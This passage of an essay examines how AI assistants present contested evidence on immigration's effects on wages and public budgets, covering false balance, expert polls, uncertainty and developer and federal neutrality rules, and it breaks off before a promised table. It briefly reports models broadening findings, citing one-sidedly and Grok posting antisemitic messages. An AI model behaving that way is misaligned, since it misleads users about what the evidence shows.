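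Their standard for the science was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose position changed over those years. In its first report, in 1990, the panel said that the warming so far could be largely natural. By 2001 it attributed most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases. Equal space was therefore much easier to defend in 1990 than in 2002, although the paper finds a significant gap between the press and the science in both years. The right weights change as evidence comes in, so an assistant can give false balance because its information is old.

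Inkstain (2008), a blog, accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that Boykoff and Boykoff's paper mixes up what the science shows with what people should do about it. The paper also measured whether stories balanced calls for immediate, mandatory action against more cautious approaches. Climate scientists can establish that people are warming the planet, but whether governments should act at once also depends on costs and values. Similarly, an assistant can give very little weight to one side's factual claim about immigration and still treat both sides' views on how many people to admit as reasonable.

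### When readers already know the score

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found discouraging results when testing a natural remedy, which is to quote both sides and then tell readers how many experts support each.

He showed 393 Americans one of four statements about economics, along with the exact percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed.

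| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

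Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, and Koehler told them how he had picked the comments. For the statements about the carbon tax and taxi fares, those who read the comments perceived clearly less agreement among the economists and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. For the other two statements, the comments made little difference.

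The effect was modest, and it wasn't statistically significant when participants predicted how many of 20 more economists would agree. But this was a demanding test of the effect, since the right answer was on the same screen. An assistant that quotes one economist from each side and adds that "most" agree with the first gives its users less information than Koehler gave participants.

In three earlier experiments with film reviews, he found a similar effect. Reading the most positive and the most negative review lowered people's estimates of good films' scores by about 2 to 5 points out of 100, even though they had also seen how many critics liked each film. Choosing typical views can mislead too. In one of these experiments, participants who read two typical reviews perceived more agreement among critics than those who saw only the counts, even though critics were divided on half the films.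 An assistant that cites two mainstream economists who both find a near-zero average effect could similarly hide a real dispute.

Imundo (2021) found much the same in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how much experts agreed, whether or not the contrarian was an expert, and even when the mainstream view appeared beside it. Reading a statement about the weight of the evidence afterwards helped, so such statements are worth including, but they probably don't undo all of the harm.

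### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The opposite mistake is false certainty, which can look attractive if people distrust anyone who admits to being unsure. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that people noticed when a number was uncertain, but that giving a numerical range reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly. Saying in words that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust more. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website, in which people read figures such as the change in British unemployment with a range, with a verbal statement of uncertainty, or alone.

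The difference may arise because readers can see from a range how much higher the figure could be, but have to guess when told "it could be somewhat higher". For wages, that favors giving the confidence interval over adding "although this is uncertain".

These experiments dealt with the margin of error on a single official figure, but a mixed literature is harder to present. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on several kinds of scientific uncertainty. Telling people about error ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive effects on outcomes such as trust, but telling them that scientists disagree often had negative effects. An assistant may therefore lose some trust by reporting that economists disagree about immigration's effect on dropouts' wages.

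Lower trust in an AI's answers isn't necessarily bad, though a developer who measured only trust would count it as a failure. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted it less and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate because they copied fewer of its mistakes.

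### Which experts to trust

Most people who ask about wages can't check a regression, so they have to decide which economists to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: how well the experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, what interests or biases they may have, and how often they have been right before.

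Credentials don't help much in choosing between the two sides, because Borjas is a Harvard professor and Card has a Nobel prize. Track records are thin, since there is no known true effect of immigration on wages to check estimates against. Researchers' politics might matter, but the evidence that they shift results is disputed. That leaves the arguments and the number of experts on each side. An assistant can assess the arguments better than most laypeople because it can read both sides' papers in full, but it still needs to be careful about relying on the number of experts.

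Goldman explains when an additional expert adds evidence. Suppose that one economist, Xavier, concludes that immigration lowered wages in a city, and another, Yolanda, agrees. Her agreement multiplies the odds that he is right by

Pr(Yolanda agrees, given that Xavier is right) / Pr(Yolanda agrees, given that Xavier is wrong)

If Yolanda always repeats what Xavier says, she agrees with him whether he is right or wrong, so her agreement is no evidence that he is right. If she checks the data herself, always agrees when he is right and catches half of his mistakes, she is twice as likely to agree when he is right as when he is wrong (1/0.5), so her agreement doubles the odds that he is right.

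A similar calculation shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of a large group. If *n* experts make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. With *ρ* at 0.5, forty economists are worth about two independent ones. Even with *ρ* at 0.1, they are worth only about eight. Web searches can mislead an assistant for the same reason, because ten articles that all cite one study of Miami amount to one finding. The Cato Institute and the Center for Immigration Studies both build on the National Academies' budget study, so if they agreed on some figure, that might only mean they had both copied it.

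### Meeting in the middle

Philosophers have a related debate about disagreement between *epistemic peers*, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should become much less confident, because neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake. Christensen and Adam Elga argue that people should also move toward their peers' views in harder disputes. Thomas Kelly objects that what one should believe depends on what the evidence supports, so a peer who has reasoned well shouldn't have to move halfway toward the view of one who has reasoned badly.

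Averaging conflicting estimates can mislead, as it does in the Miami dispute. Borjas's early estimate was that dropouts' wages fell 2.63% for each 1% increase in the city's workforce, while Peri and Yasenov's was that they rose 0.56%. The midpoint is a fall of about 1.0%. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared standard error gives a fall of about 0.4%, because Peri and Yasenov's standard error is smaller. Neither average is very meaningful. The two studies use overlapping survey data, so their errors aren't independent, and they count different people as low-skilled natives, so an average describes neither group.

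An assistant's task is a little easier because it is a third party here. When it can check an objection, it should stand by what it finds. For example, it should give no weight to the Miami regression that was bound to come out near zero, however many economists cite it. But good economists differ in their judgment on whether to count Hispanic workers as natives, so an assistant does better to report both results and explain the choice behind them.

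### Polls of economists

Polling experts is a quicker way to find out what they think. Koehler took his four statements from the University of Chicago's regular polls of economists at leading American universities, which the Clark Center, formerly the IGM Forum, runs. In 2013 the center asked the panel about two statements on low-skilled immigration. One was that "the average US citizen would be better off" if more low-skilled foreign workers could legally enter the country each year. The other was that "many low-skilled American workers would be substantially worse off" unless somebody compensated them.

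The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reported that slightly more than half of the panel agreed with the first statement and 28% were uncertain. Half agreed with the second, and nearly a third were uncertain. Its article concluded that even the world's leading economists can't agree.

That makes the panel sound more divided than it was. The Clark Center's page lists 46 economists, five of whom didn't answer. The percentages apparently include those five, since 28% fits 13 out of 46 but no whole number out of 41. Without them, nearly 60% agreed that the average citizen would gain, 32% were uncertain, and at most about 10% disagreed. The panel split in much the same way on the second statement. The main division was between economists who agreed and economists who weren't sure, so an answer that quoted one who agreed and one who disagreed would misrepresent the panel.

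The two results are also compatible, because an economist can believe that the average citizen gains and that many low-skilled workers lose. About half the panel agreed with each statement, so some may well have agreed with both.

The panelists' comments show how much depended on the wording. Barry Eichengreen asked who counts as "average" when skilled natives gain and unskilled ones lose, while Abhijit Banerjee took the word to mean the median worker. Christopher Udry was sure that some workers would be hurt but doubted that "many" would be. Joseph Altonji, who wrote one of the early studies comparing cities, expected a negative but modest effect on low-skilled workers. So a panelist could reject the second statement and still believe that immigration lowers low-skilled wages. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* reports that since September 2022 its polls have used "substantial"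 only for an effect large enough to matter for the behavior involved, which helps but doesn't set a numerical threshold.

Most panelists are not specialists in immigration, and some rely on the same specialists. Jonathan Levin cited Card's work in both of his comments, so counting the two as independent votes would be a mistake. Four years before Borjas published his main paper on the Mariel question, Robert Hall wrote that the question was still open.

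The level of agreement can depend heavily on the question. When the panel considered highly educated immigrants, also in 2013, Econlib (2013) described "very lop-sided agreement" that the average citizen would benefit. Caroline Hoxby answered "uncertain" with a confidence of ten out of ten, and Econlib jokingly gave her an award for the strangest answer. Her answer makes sense, because someone who has read the studies closely can be very sure that they don't settle the matter. In the later poll, she explained that economists only partly understand how immigration affects the wider economy.

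An open letter is much weaker evidence than a poll. In the American Immigration Council's *An Open Letter from 1,470 Economists on Immigration*, the signers describe "near universal agreement" on immigration's broad economic benefits. But only people who agree sign a letter, so 1,470 signatures can't show how many economists declined or were never asked. The signers also acknowledge that immigration has costs for Americans in some industries and for those with less education, which someone quoting only the number of signatures would leave out.

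Other surveys ask economists about policy. Open Borders, an advocacy site, cites an older survey of 210 economists in which 16.7% thought American immigration was too high and 29.5% were neutral. An assistant shouldn't offer these results as evidence about wages, because views on policy also depend on how someone weighs a dropout's wages against a migrant's opportunities, and economists are no more expert on that than anyone else.

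In the 2013 polls of one panel of economists, more than half of those who answered thought low-skilled immigration would benefit the average American, and more than half thought it would substantially hurt many low-skilled workers. About a third were unsure about each statement. An assistant can report these results, but they don't support the claim that "economists agree that immigration doesn't lower wages", because neither statement mentioned wages.

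### Simplifying for a good cause

Some experts know all this and simplify anyway. The philosopher Dan Williams uses the term *highbrow misinformation* for misleading claims from respected institutions such as universities and serious newspapers. These claims often rely on true facts used selectively. In Persuasion's *How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation*, he questions the common view that misinformation comes mainly from populists and social media, and argues that establishment institutions are prone to groupthink but still have value. The political scientist Alexander Kustov has applied the idea to immigration, where scholars may oversimplify because they believe they are helping a good cause. For instance, "the average effect on native wages is close to zero" easily becomes "immigration doesn't lower wages", which leaves out the uncomfortable evidence about the lowest-paid.

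Scholars who do this presumably hope to reduce hostility to immigrants, but it may not work. Evidence from climate change is mixed on whether hearing that experts agree changes people's minds. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* reanalyzes a prominent study that claimed it does, disputes that study's conclusion, and cites other experiments that found no effect. A restaurant worker who is told that immigration never lowers wages, and then finds the British estimate for the lowest-paid, has good reason to doubt the next thing an economist says. Van der Bles's experiments suggest that giving the range in the first place would have reduced trust only slightly.

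A serious objection is that people who want to prevent a policy can use honest uncertainty as an excuse to delay it. Boykoff and Boykoff describe how, in December 2002, senior American officials cited "numerous uncertainties" about global warming and called for a decade of research before the government went beyond voluntary measures. The details really were uncertain, but the officials treated that as a reason to wait, even though warming could also have turned out worse than expected. A scientist who saw this coming might reasonably have wanted to leave out the caveats.

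On immigration, it is less obvious whom delay would help, because saying "we need more research" favors those who support the current law, whether it is strict or generous. Uncertainty also doesn't always justify waiting. Suppose immigration is equally likely to cost each dropout in a city $1,000 a year in wages or nothing. The expected loss is $500 a year per dropout, and the city can decide now whether to pay for retraining, change its policy on immigrants or accept the loss for the sake of other benefits.

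An assistant can deal with much of this problem by saying exactly what is uncertain. People could use "economists disagree about immigration and wages" to postpone almost any decision, but they would find that harder with "the average effect is small, but economists disagree about how much high-school dropouts lose, if anything". The second statement is also more accurate, and it leaves users to decide how much a possible loss to dropouts should count.

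## What should a good answer contain?

A good answer to "Does immigration lower wages?" does seven things. It identifies the quantity the user means, gives the main finding and its size, and shows how much the results vary. It names the two or three research choices behind most of the variation and mentions who gains and who loses. It also separates the value judgment from the evidence and describes what evidence would change the conclusion. This fits in about 120 words.

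The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that worked on communicating evidence, argued that decision-makers should be able to make up their own minds. *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) lists the Centre's five rules: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and inoculate readers against misinformation. These are good rules, but they don't specify what an assistant should put in its first sentence.

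### The question and the main finding

An assistant that doesn't identify the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated, may answer the wrong question. Suppose a roofer who left school at 16 asks whether immigration lowers wages, and the assistant replies that the average effect is close to zero. That is accurate, but the average includes people in very different jobs, and the roofer wanted to know about roofers. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) urges sociologists to state their target quantity precisely, and an assistant can do so in a few words, such as "for US-born workers as a whole". It could also ask what the user means, but most people who ask a short question want an answer first, so it is usually better to answer the most likely version, say which version that is, and offer to answer another.

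A good answer should also give the size of the effect, because "immigration lowers wages" could describe a 0.1% fall or a 30% fall. In the wage meta-analysis, the average effect was a fall of about 0.27% for each percentage point that immigrants add to the workforce. For someone earning $40,000, that would be about $108 a year.

"Immigration lowers wages" is also a *generic*, a claim about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people and two chatbots one-sentence research findings in different wordings. Participants took generics to apply more broadly than hedged or past-tense versions. Laypeople read the generics more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read them more broadly still. So an economist may write "immigration lowers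 wages" to describe dropouts in a few cities, and readers may think it applies to everyone.

When asked how to report a typical finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic statement, which ChatGPT-5 chose most often. Participants also disliked "might", and one wrote that it doesn't take "any study at all to say that".

Chatbots often turn specific findings into general claims that the original researchers avoided. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Those models are now old, and Claude models did much better even then,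 so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. A good answer should still name the place and group studied and keep the past tense, as in "pay fell by 0.19% for Germans who kept their jobs in the border districts".

### An average and a range

Study results vary partly because of sampling error and partly because immigration has different effects in different places. A *random-effects model* separates the two. It assumes that each setting, such as a country in a particular decade, has its own true effect, and that these true effects follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*. If researchers estimate the mean with a standard error of *s*, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect is

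*μ* ± 1.96*s*

Someone who wants to know about a new setting faces two sources of uncertainty. The estimated average may be wrong, which contributes a variance of *s*², and the new setting will differ from the average, which contributes *τ*². The two are independent, so their variances add up, and the *prediction interval* is about

*μ* ± 1.96√(*τ*² + *s*²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *μ* = −0.15, *s* = 0.05 and *τ* = 0.5, all in percent of native wages per percentage point of immigrants. The 95% interval for the average effect is then −0.25 to −0.05. Since √(*s*² + *τ*²) is about 0.502, the 95% interval for the effect in a new setting is much wider, from −1.13 to 0.83. "Slightly negative on average" and "could go either way here" are both true. Under this model, wages would fall in about 62% of new settings and rise in the rest.

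If an assistant gave a mayor only the first interval, the mayor would expect a small fall in local wages but might see a large fall or a rise. More studies of the same kind wouldn't narrow the prediction interval much, because even if they reduced *s* to zero, it would still run from −1.13 to 0.83. To narrow it further, researchers would have to find out why settings differ.

In practice *τ* is also an estimate. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains that the usual formula allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger number when there are few studies. With ten studies the number is 2.31, which widens the range to −1.31 to 1.01. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) adds that the 95% holds only on average across many meta-analyses. When studies are few, most intervals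 cover nearly all the true effects but some cover far fewer, so a single published interval is a rough guide.

A worse problem in the wage literature is that it pools different estimands. Imagine four perfect studies of how 1% more labor affects wages in one economy. The first finds that low-educated natives lose 0.75%, the second that high-educated natives gain 0.5%, the third that the average native's wage doesn't change, and the fourth that the gap between the two education groups widens by 1.25%, which it records as −1.25. Their average is −0.375, which isn't the effect on any of these groups. A fifth study, again of low-educated natives, would move the average to −0.45 although nothing in the economy had changed. The results would also look very heterogeneous, even though every study is right. An assistant should therefore give the range for one estimand, or warn the user if it can't.

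### Reasons, winners and values

If an assistant says only that results vary, the user may conclude that economists are guessing. The assistant should name the two or three research choices that change the answer most. In the Miami dispute, the choice of survey mattered much more than the choice of comparison cities, so an assistant with room for one technical detail should explain the survey.

An assistant that doesn't say who gains and who loses may tell people who lost money that nothing happened to them. It makes the same mistake about budgets if it reports the federal gain but leaves out state and local costs.

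A value judgment usually enters an answer unnoticed after the word "so", as in "the average effect is small, so there is no reason to admit fewer people" or "dropouts lose, so the country should admit fewer people". One clause saying that the conclusion also depends on values is enough to prevent this, and a lecture on values would be tiresome.

Finally, an assistant should say what evidence would change the picture, because otherwise the disagreement sounds permanent. It should name a specific observation, since "more research is needed" fits any topic. For example, if records that followed American high school dropouts through a large rise in immigration showed their pay falling by several percent, the case that immigration seriously hurts their wages would be much stronger. The assistant should also say that data alone won't settle some disputes, such as whether to count a share of defense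 spending as a cost of immigration.

### Finding and reading the studies

An assistant can include all seven parts and still be wrong if it has misread the research. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 268 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are careful expert summaries of medical studies. The systems could search the web but not see the reviews, and the study compared their conclusions with the experts' fact by fact. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy and coverage, the best of the eight systems in the main test scored 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.411. Typical errors were reversing a treatment's effect, misjudging the quality of the evidence and drawing conclusions that were too broad.

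A true statement that the review doesn't support also lowers the score, so a score of 0.411 doesn't mean that 59% of the statements were false. But the experts' own conclusions scored much higher on the same scale, at 0.95. Among 20 logs that Jung and colleagues examined, 18 contained mistakes in putting the evidence together and six contained mistakes in finding or choosing it, so bad searching was not the main cause of the gap.

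Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave models the same studies that experts had used in their systematic reviews. Most of the models were overconfident, and none were as skeptical of weak findings as the experts were. In research on immigration and wages, a model with this flaw would give a sample of 16 men in Miami as much weight as records of the whole German workforce.

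An agent that searches can still write a one-sided report, even if every citation is accurate, because it may first find studies showing wage losses, search for more of the same and stop early. In *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two fairly small models searched the same sets of medical studies, with either the supporting or the opposing ones ranked first. The order changed the average direction of what the models read by 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, though some of that was probably chance variation between runs. An easy precaution is to search for wage losses, wage gains and no effect before reading anything closely.

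Models also tend to cite work less critically than people do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. Humans had cited work to disagree or compare in 19% of cases, and the models did so in 11% to 17%. The models replaced critical sentences with supportive ones 13% to 31% of the time, but replaced supportive sentences with critical ones only 4% to 8% of the time. They also favored highly cited papers. The task required some guessing, since the models saw only the surrounding text, but *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found a similar preference for highly cited papers in an audit of ten models. On immigration, an assistant with these tendencies would probably cite Card's and Borjas's famous papers and miss the later objections to them.

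Checking whether both sides appear is not enough to test for all this. Using that measure, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepTRACE* that GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of debate questions, and Microsoft Copilot's equivalent to 94.8%. The measure passes any answer with at least one statement for each side, so it would pass an answer with false balance and could fail a correct answer to a settled question.

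### Two answers about wages

Here is a weak answer to "Does immigration lower wages?"

> The effect of immigration on wages is complex and hotly debated. Some economists, such as George Borjas, find that immigration significantly lowers American workers' wages. Others, such as David Card, find little or no effect. Immigrants can compete with native workers for jobs, but they also start businesses, buy goods and services, and fill labor shortages. Most studies show that immigration benefits the economy overall, so fears about wages are largely unfounded. However, the effects may vary with factors such as industry, location, education and time period. It is important to consider multiple perspectives before forming an opinion.

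A better one is about as long:

> Immigration doesn't lower the average native-born worker's pay by much. Pooled results from 23 countries suggest that pay falls by about 0.3% when immigrants' share of the workforce rises by one percentage point, but that average mixes different kinds of study, and some places saw gains. Economists disagree mainly about workers who didn't finish high school. Some find clear losses for them and others find almost none, depending on whom they count as low-skilled and which survey they use. Records that follow individual Americans through a rise in immigration would help settle the dispute. Earlier immigrants usually face the most competition from new arrivals, while workers whose skills complement the newcomers' can gain. How to weigh one group's losses against another's gains is a question of values.

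The weak answer gives false balance when it presents Borjas and Card as disagreeing about American workers in general, and false certainty when it calls fears about wages "largely unfounded". It gives no numbers and lists factors without saying whether any of them raises or lowers wages. Its last sentence is so general that it would fit an answer on another topic, such as nuclear power.

The better answer gives the group and the finding in its first sentence. The 0.3% figure comes from the meta-analysis by Nedoncelle and colleagues, so an answer that cites it must also include the warning about mixed studies. In real use, the assistant should also link to its sources.

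### Two answers about budgets

The weak answer to "Do immigrants cost the government money?" leans the other way:

> Immigration is a significant burden on taxpayers. The National Academies of Sciences, which advise the government, found that immigrants cost as much as $299 billion a year. Each illegal immigrant costs about $68,000 over a lifetime. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office found that the recent surge cost states and cities $9.2 billion in 2023 alone, with the largest increases in schooling, shelter and border security. In Denmark, non-Western immigrants and their descendants cost the public finances 31 billion kroner in 2018. Some libertarian groups claim that immigrants pay more than they receive, but those groups want more immigration. With the government already deep in debt, the evidence shows that the country can't afford to keep admitting people at this rate.

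All its figures come from real estimates. The trouble is what it leaves out:

| Figure in the weak answer | What the user should also know |
|---|---|
| $299 billion a year | It is the highest of eight scenarios, and the lowest is $43 billion. Some of the same study's 75-year projections show a gain. |
| $68,000 over a lifetime | It comes from a group that wants less immigration, and it doesn't apply to legal immigrants. |
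| $9.2 billion for states and cities | The same office estimated a much larger gain for the federal budget. |
| 31 billion kroner | Denmark has a different welfare system, and its Western immigrants contributed 7 billion. |

The weak answer also mentions the motives of libertarian groups but not those of the group behind the $68,000. A better version would be:

> Whether immigration helps or hurts public budgets depends on which government you mean and how many years you count. In 2024, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the rise in immigration since 2021 would cut federal deficits by an average of $60 billion to $80 billion a year through 2034. For states and cities, the same rise had a net cost of about $9 billion in 2023, largely for schools and shelters. Lifetime estimates range from large gains to large costs, depending on whether researchers include immigrants' children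 and assign immigrants a share of the cost of defense and old debt. People with more education usually contribute more, and those who arrive near retirement usually cost more. Tax records for immigrants' grown children would narrow the range. Whether to admit people who may cost money, such as refugees, is a question of values.

The better answer converts the office's eleven-year federal total into a yearly figure, because the $9 billion local cost covers only one year. Per year, the federal gain is about seven to nine times as large as the local loss. Comparing the full eleven-year total with the one-year cost could make it look nearly a hundred times as large.

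### Wording, order and one-sentence answers

In the United States, "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" often signal the speaker's politics. The first phrase emphasizes that someone broke the law, while the second can make the violation sound like a paperwork problem. Neither term is exact, because people who overstay a visa do have documents, and someone who crossed the border unlawfully may have permission to stay while an asylum claim is pending. "Immigrants without legal status" is longer but closer to what most studies try to measure. An assistant can use it without correcting a user who prefers another term, and should give the same figures whichever term the user chooses.

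Identifying the right group of immigrants matters more than which label the assistant uses for them. An estimate for people without legal status is weak evidence about immigrants in general, so the assistant should check whom a study covered before quoting it. It should also choose other words carefully, because "costs taxpayers" suggests that immigrants don't pay taxes, and "surge" (the Congressional Budget Office's word) sounds more alarming than "rise".

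The order in which an answer presents facts can slant it even when every sentence is true. "The average effect is small, but dropouts may lose" sounds like a warning, and reversing the two clauses makes it sound reassuring. A sensible rule is to begin with the group the user asked about and then give the most important exception. If the user didn't specify a group, the assistant should use the same order whatever answer the user seems to want.

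When a user wants a one-sentence answer, it should still state a finding, because "It's complicated" gives the user no information. On wages, the assistant could say, "Immigration changes the average native-born worker's pay very little, but economists disagree about whether it lowers pay for workers without a high-school diploma." On budgets, it could say, "Recent immigration to the US has probably helped the federal budget and cost states and cities money, while estimates of immigrants' lifetime effect depend on what you count." Both answers give the group or level of government affected, the direction of the effect and the biggest reservation. The assistant can leave the technical choices and missing evidence for a follow-up question.

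### Length, vagueness and the choice of estimand

Some users will find even 120 words too long. They have a point, because longer answers take more time to read, and Jung and colleagues found that longer conclusions generally covered more of the experts' points but were less accurate. The answer should therefore be in the first sentence, so that anyone who stops there still has it. The case for cutting the rest is weaker, since it takes about half a minute to read.

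A more serious complaint is that all this detail lets an assistant avoid answering. It sometimes does, as in the weak answer on wages. One test is whether any future finding could show the answer to be wrong. Good evidence that immigration had cut the average native's pay by 5% would refute "not by much", but no finding could refute "a multifaceted issue". Another test is to delete each caveat in turn and check whether a reader would then believe something false, since a caveat that prevents no false belief is padding.

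The hardest objection to meet is that choosing which group's outcomes to report is itself political. An answer that starts with the average native treats a dollar lost by a roofer and a dollar gained by a surgeon as canceling out, while one that starts with high school dropouts gives priority to the worst-off. Both leave out the immigrants themselves, many of whom moved to earn more, and someone who cares equally about everyone's income might well begin with them. No default is neutral, but an assistant can say which group it has chosen, mention the group whose result differs most, and use the same default for users on both sides of the debate. The choice matters most in a one-sentence answer, which has room for only one group and perhaps one exception.

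## What do developers and governments ask of assistants?

Some AI developers have published the rules they want their assistants to follow on political topics, and since 2025 the US government has had rules for the models it buys. Much the same answer to a question like "Are immigrants a net cost to taxpayers?" would comply with most of these rules. They differ mainly on whether an assistant may take a side when asked and who may change its default behavior. They give little help with the harder decision of whether the evidence is clear enough to report one conclusion.

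### Anthropic's ideals and constitution

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the company's ideals for how its Claude models handle political topics. Claude should avoid "unsolicited political opinions", prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. It should be accurate on every topic and try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

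Nearly the same list appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long description of the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have. In 2025 Anthropic wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and in the constitution it also wants Claude to deserve that reputation. This is a small improvement, because an assistant could get an undeserved reputation for fairness by telling each side what it likes to hear.

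Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can change these defaults. They can turn off balanced perspectives, for example, in an app for debate practice. Customers who connect their own software to Claude don't have to follow the 2025 ideals, and can configure Claude to reflect their own values within Anthropic's usage policy.

Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained Claude toward a set of written character traits. One is to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as immigration policies without taking sides. Another is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. That aim is risky for factual questions, because an accurate answer sometimes suits one party. A model that tried to hide any lean in every reply would have to be vague about facts such as the fall in the deficit under Clinton and in inflation under Reagan.

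### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published a new version of its rulebook, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), adds that users and developers have to request a viewpoint explicitly, and that the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing their preferences.

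The ban on guessing which answer would please the user matters here because the phrase "net cost to taxpayers" suggests that the user is worried about the cost. An assistant still has to infer what the question means, such as whether "taxpayers" covers state taxes as well as federal ones.

The word "objectively" leaves a lot open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticized an earlier version, arguing that nobody can separate the choice of "important context" from the controversy itself. With immigration and budgets, most of the dispute is about which context to include, such as whether to mention children's schooling.

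OpenAI has conceded part of this, describing the Spec as "inherently underspecified" when it used a model to rank answers by how well they followed it. Its example was a rule that the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Readers could interpret this rule differently and so rank the same answers differently.

### xAI and Meta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts for its Grok models in May 2025. That July it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated", then removed it from the version running on X within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages there. The condition was sensible, but the model had to judge for itself which claims met it.

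When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. That aim would fit the budget question poorly, because the question has more than two sides. The Manhattan Institute, for example, finds a large gain from legal immigrants and a loss from unlawful ones, so its findings don't clearly support either side.

### The federal rules on "woke AI"

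On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers the language models that federal agencies buy, not those that developers offer the public. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reports that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. She also reports that complaints about bias had become a business risk for companies.

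*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's guidance to agencies, quotes the order's two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This describes well what an assistant should do when the literature is mixed, and it would rule out falsely certain claims such as "immigrants are a burden on taxpayers". It does less to prevent false balance, because an assistant could acknowledge uncertainty about everything.

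The second principle, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Neither principle includes a test for distinguishing an ideological judgment from a factual one that one party dislikes.

Vought's guidance, issued in December 2025, turned the principles into contract terms. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the rules. They must ask sellers for basic documents, such as the acceptable use policy. They may also ask for more, including the system prompt's instructions for when reliable information is contradictory, the model's scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones, and its responses to paired prompts from opposing political sides. Those are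 the right things to ask about, but they are optional. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance in Lawfare for letting sellers evaluate their own models and for its weak review of existing contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause for its contracts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others disliked the clause's "unbiased AI principles," among other parts. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the GSA made some of the changes industry groups wanted and set October 19 as the date for the clause to take effect. The Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance on truth-seeking and neutrality that month (Harper,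 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Vought's guidance expires on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### One question under three sets of rules

The table applies the three fullest sets of rules to "Are immigrants a net cost to taxpayers?"

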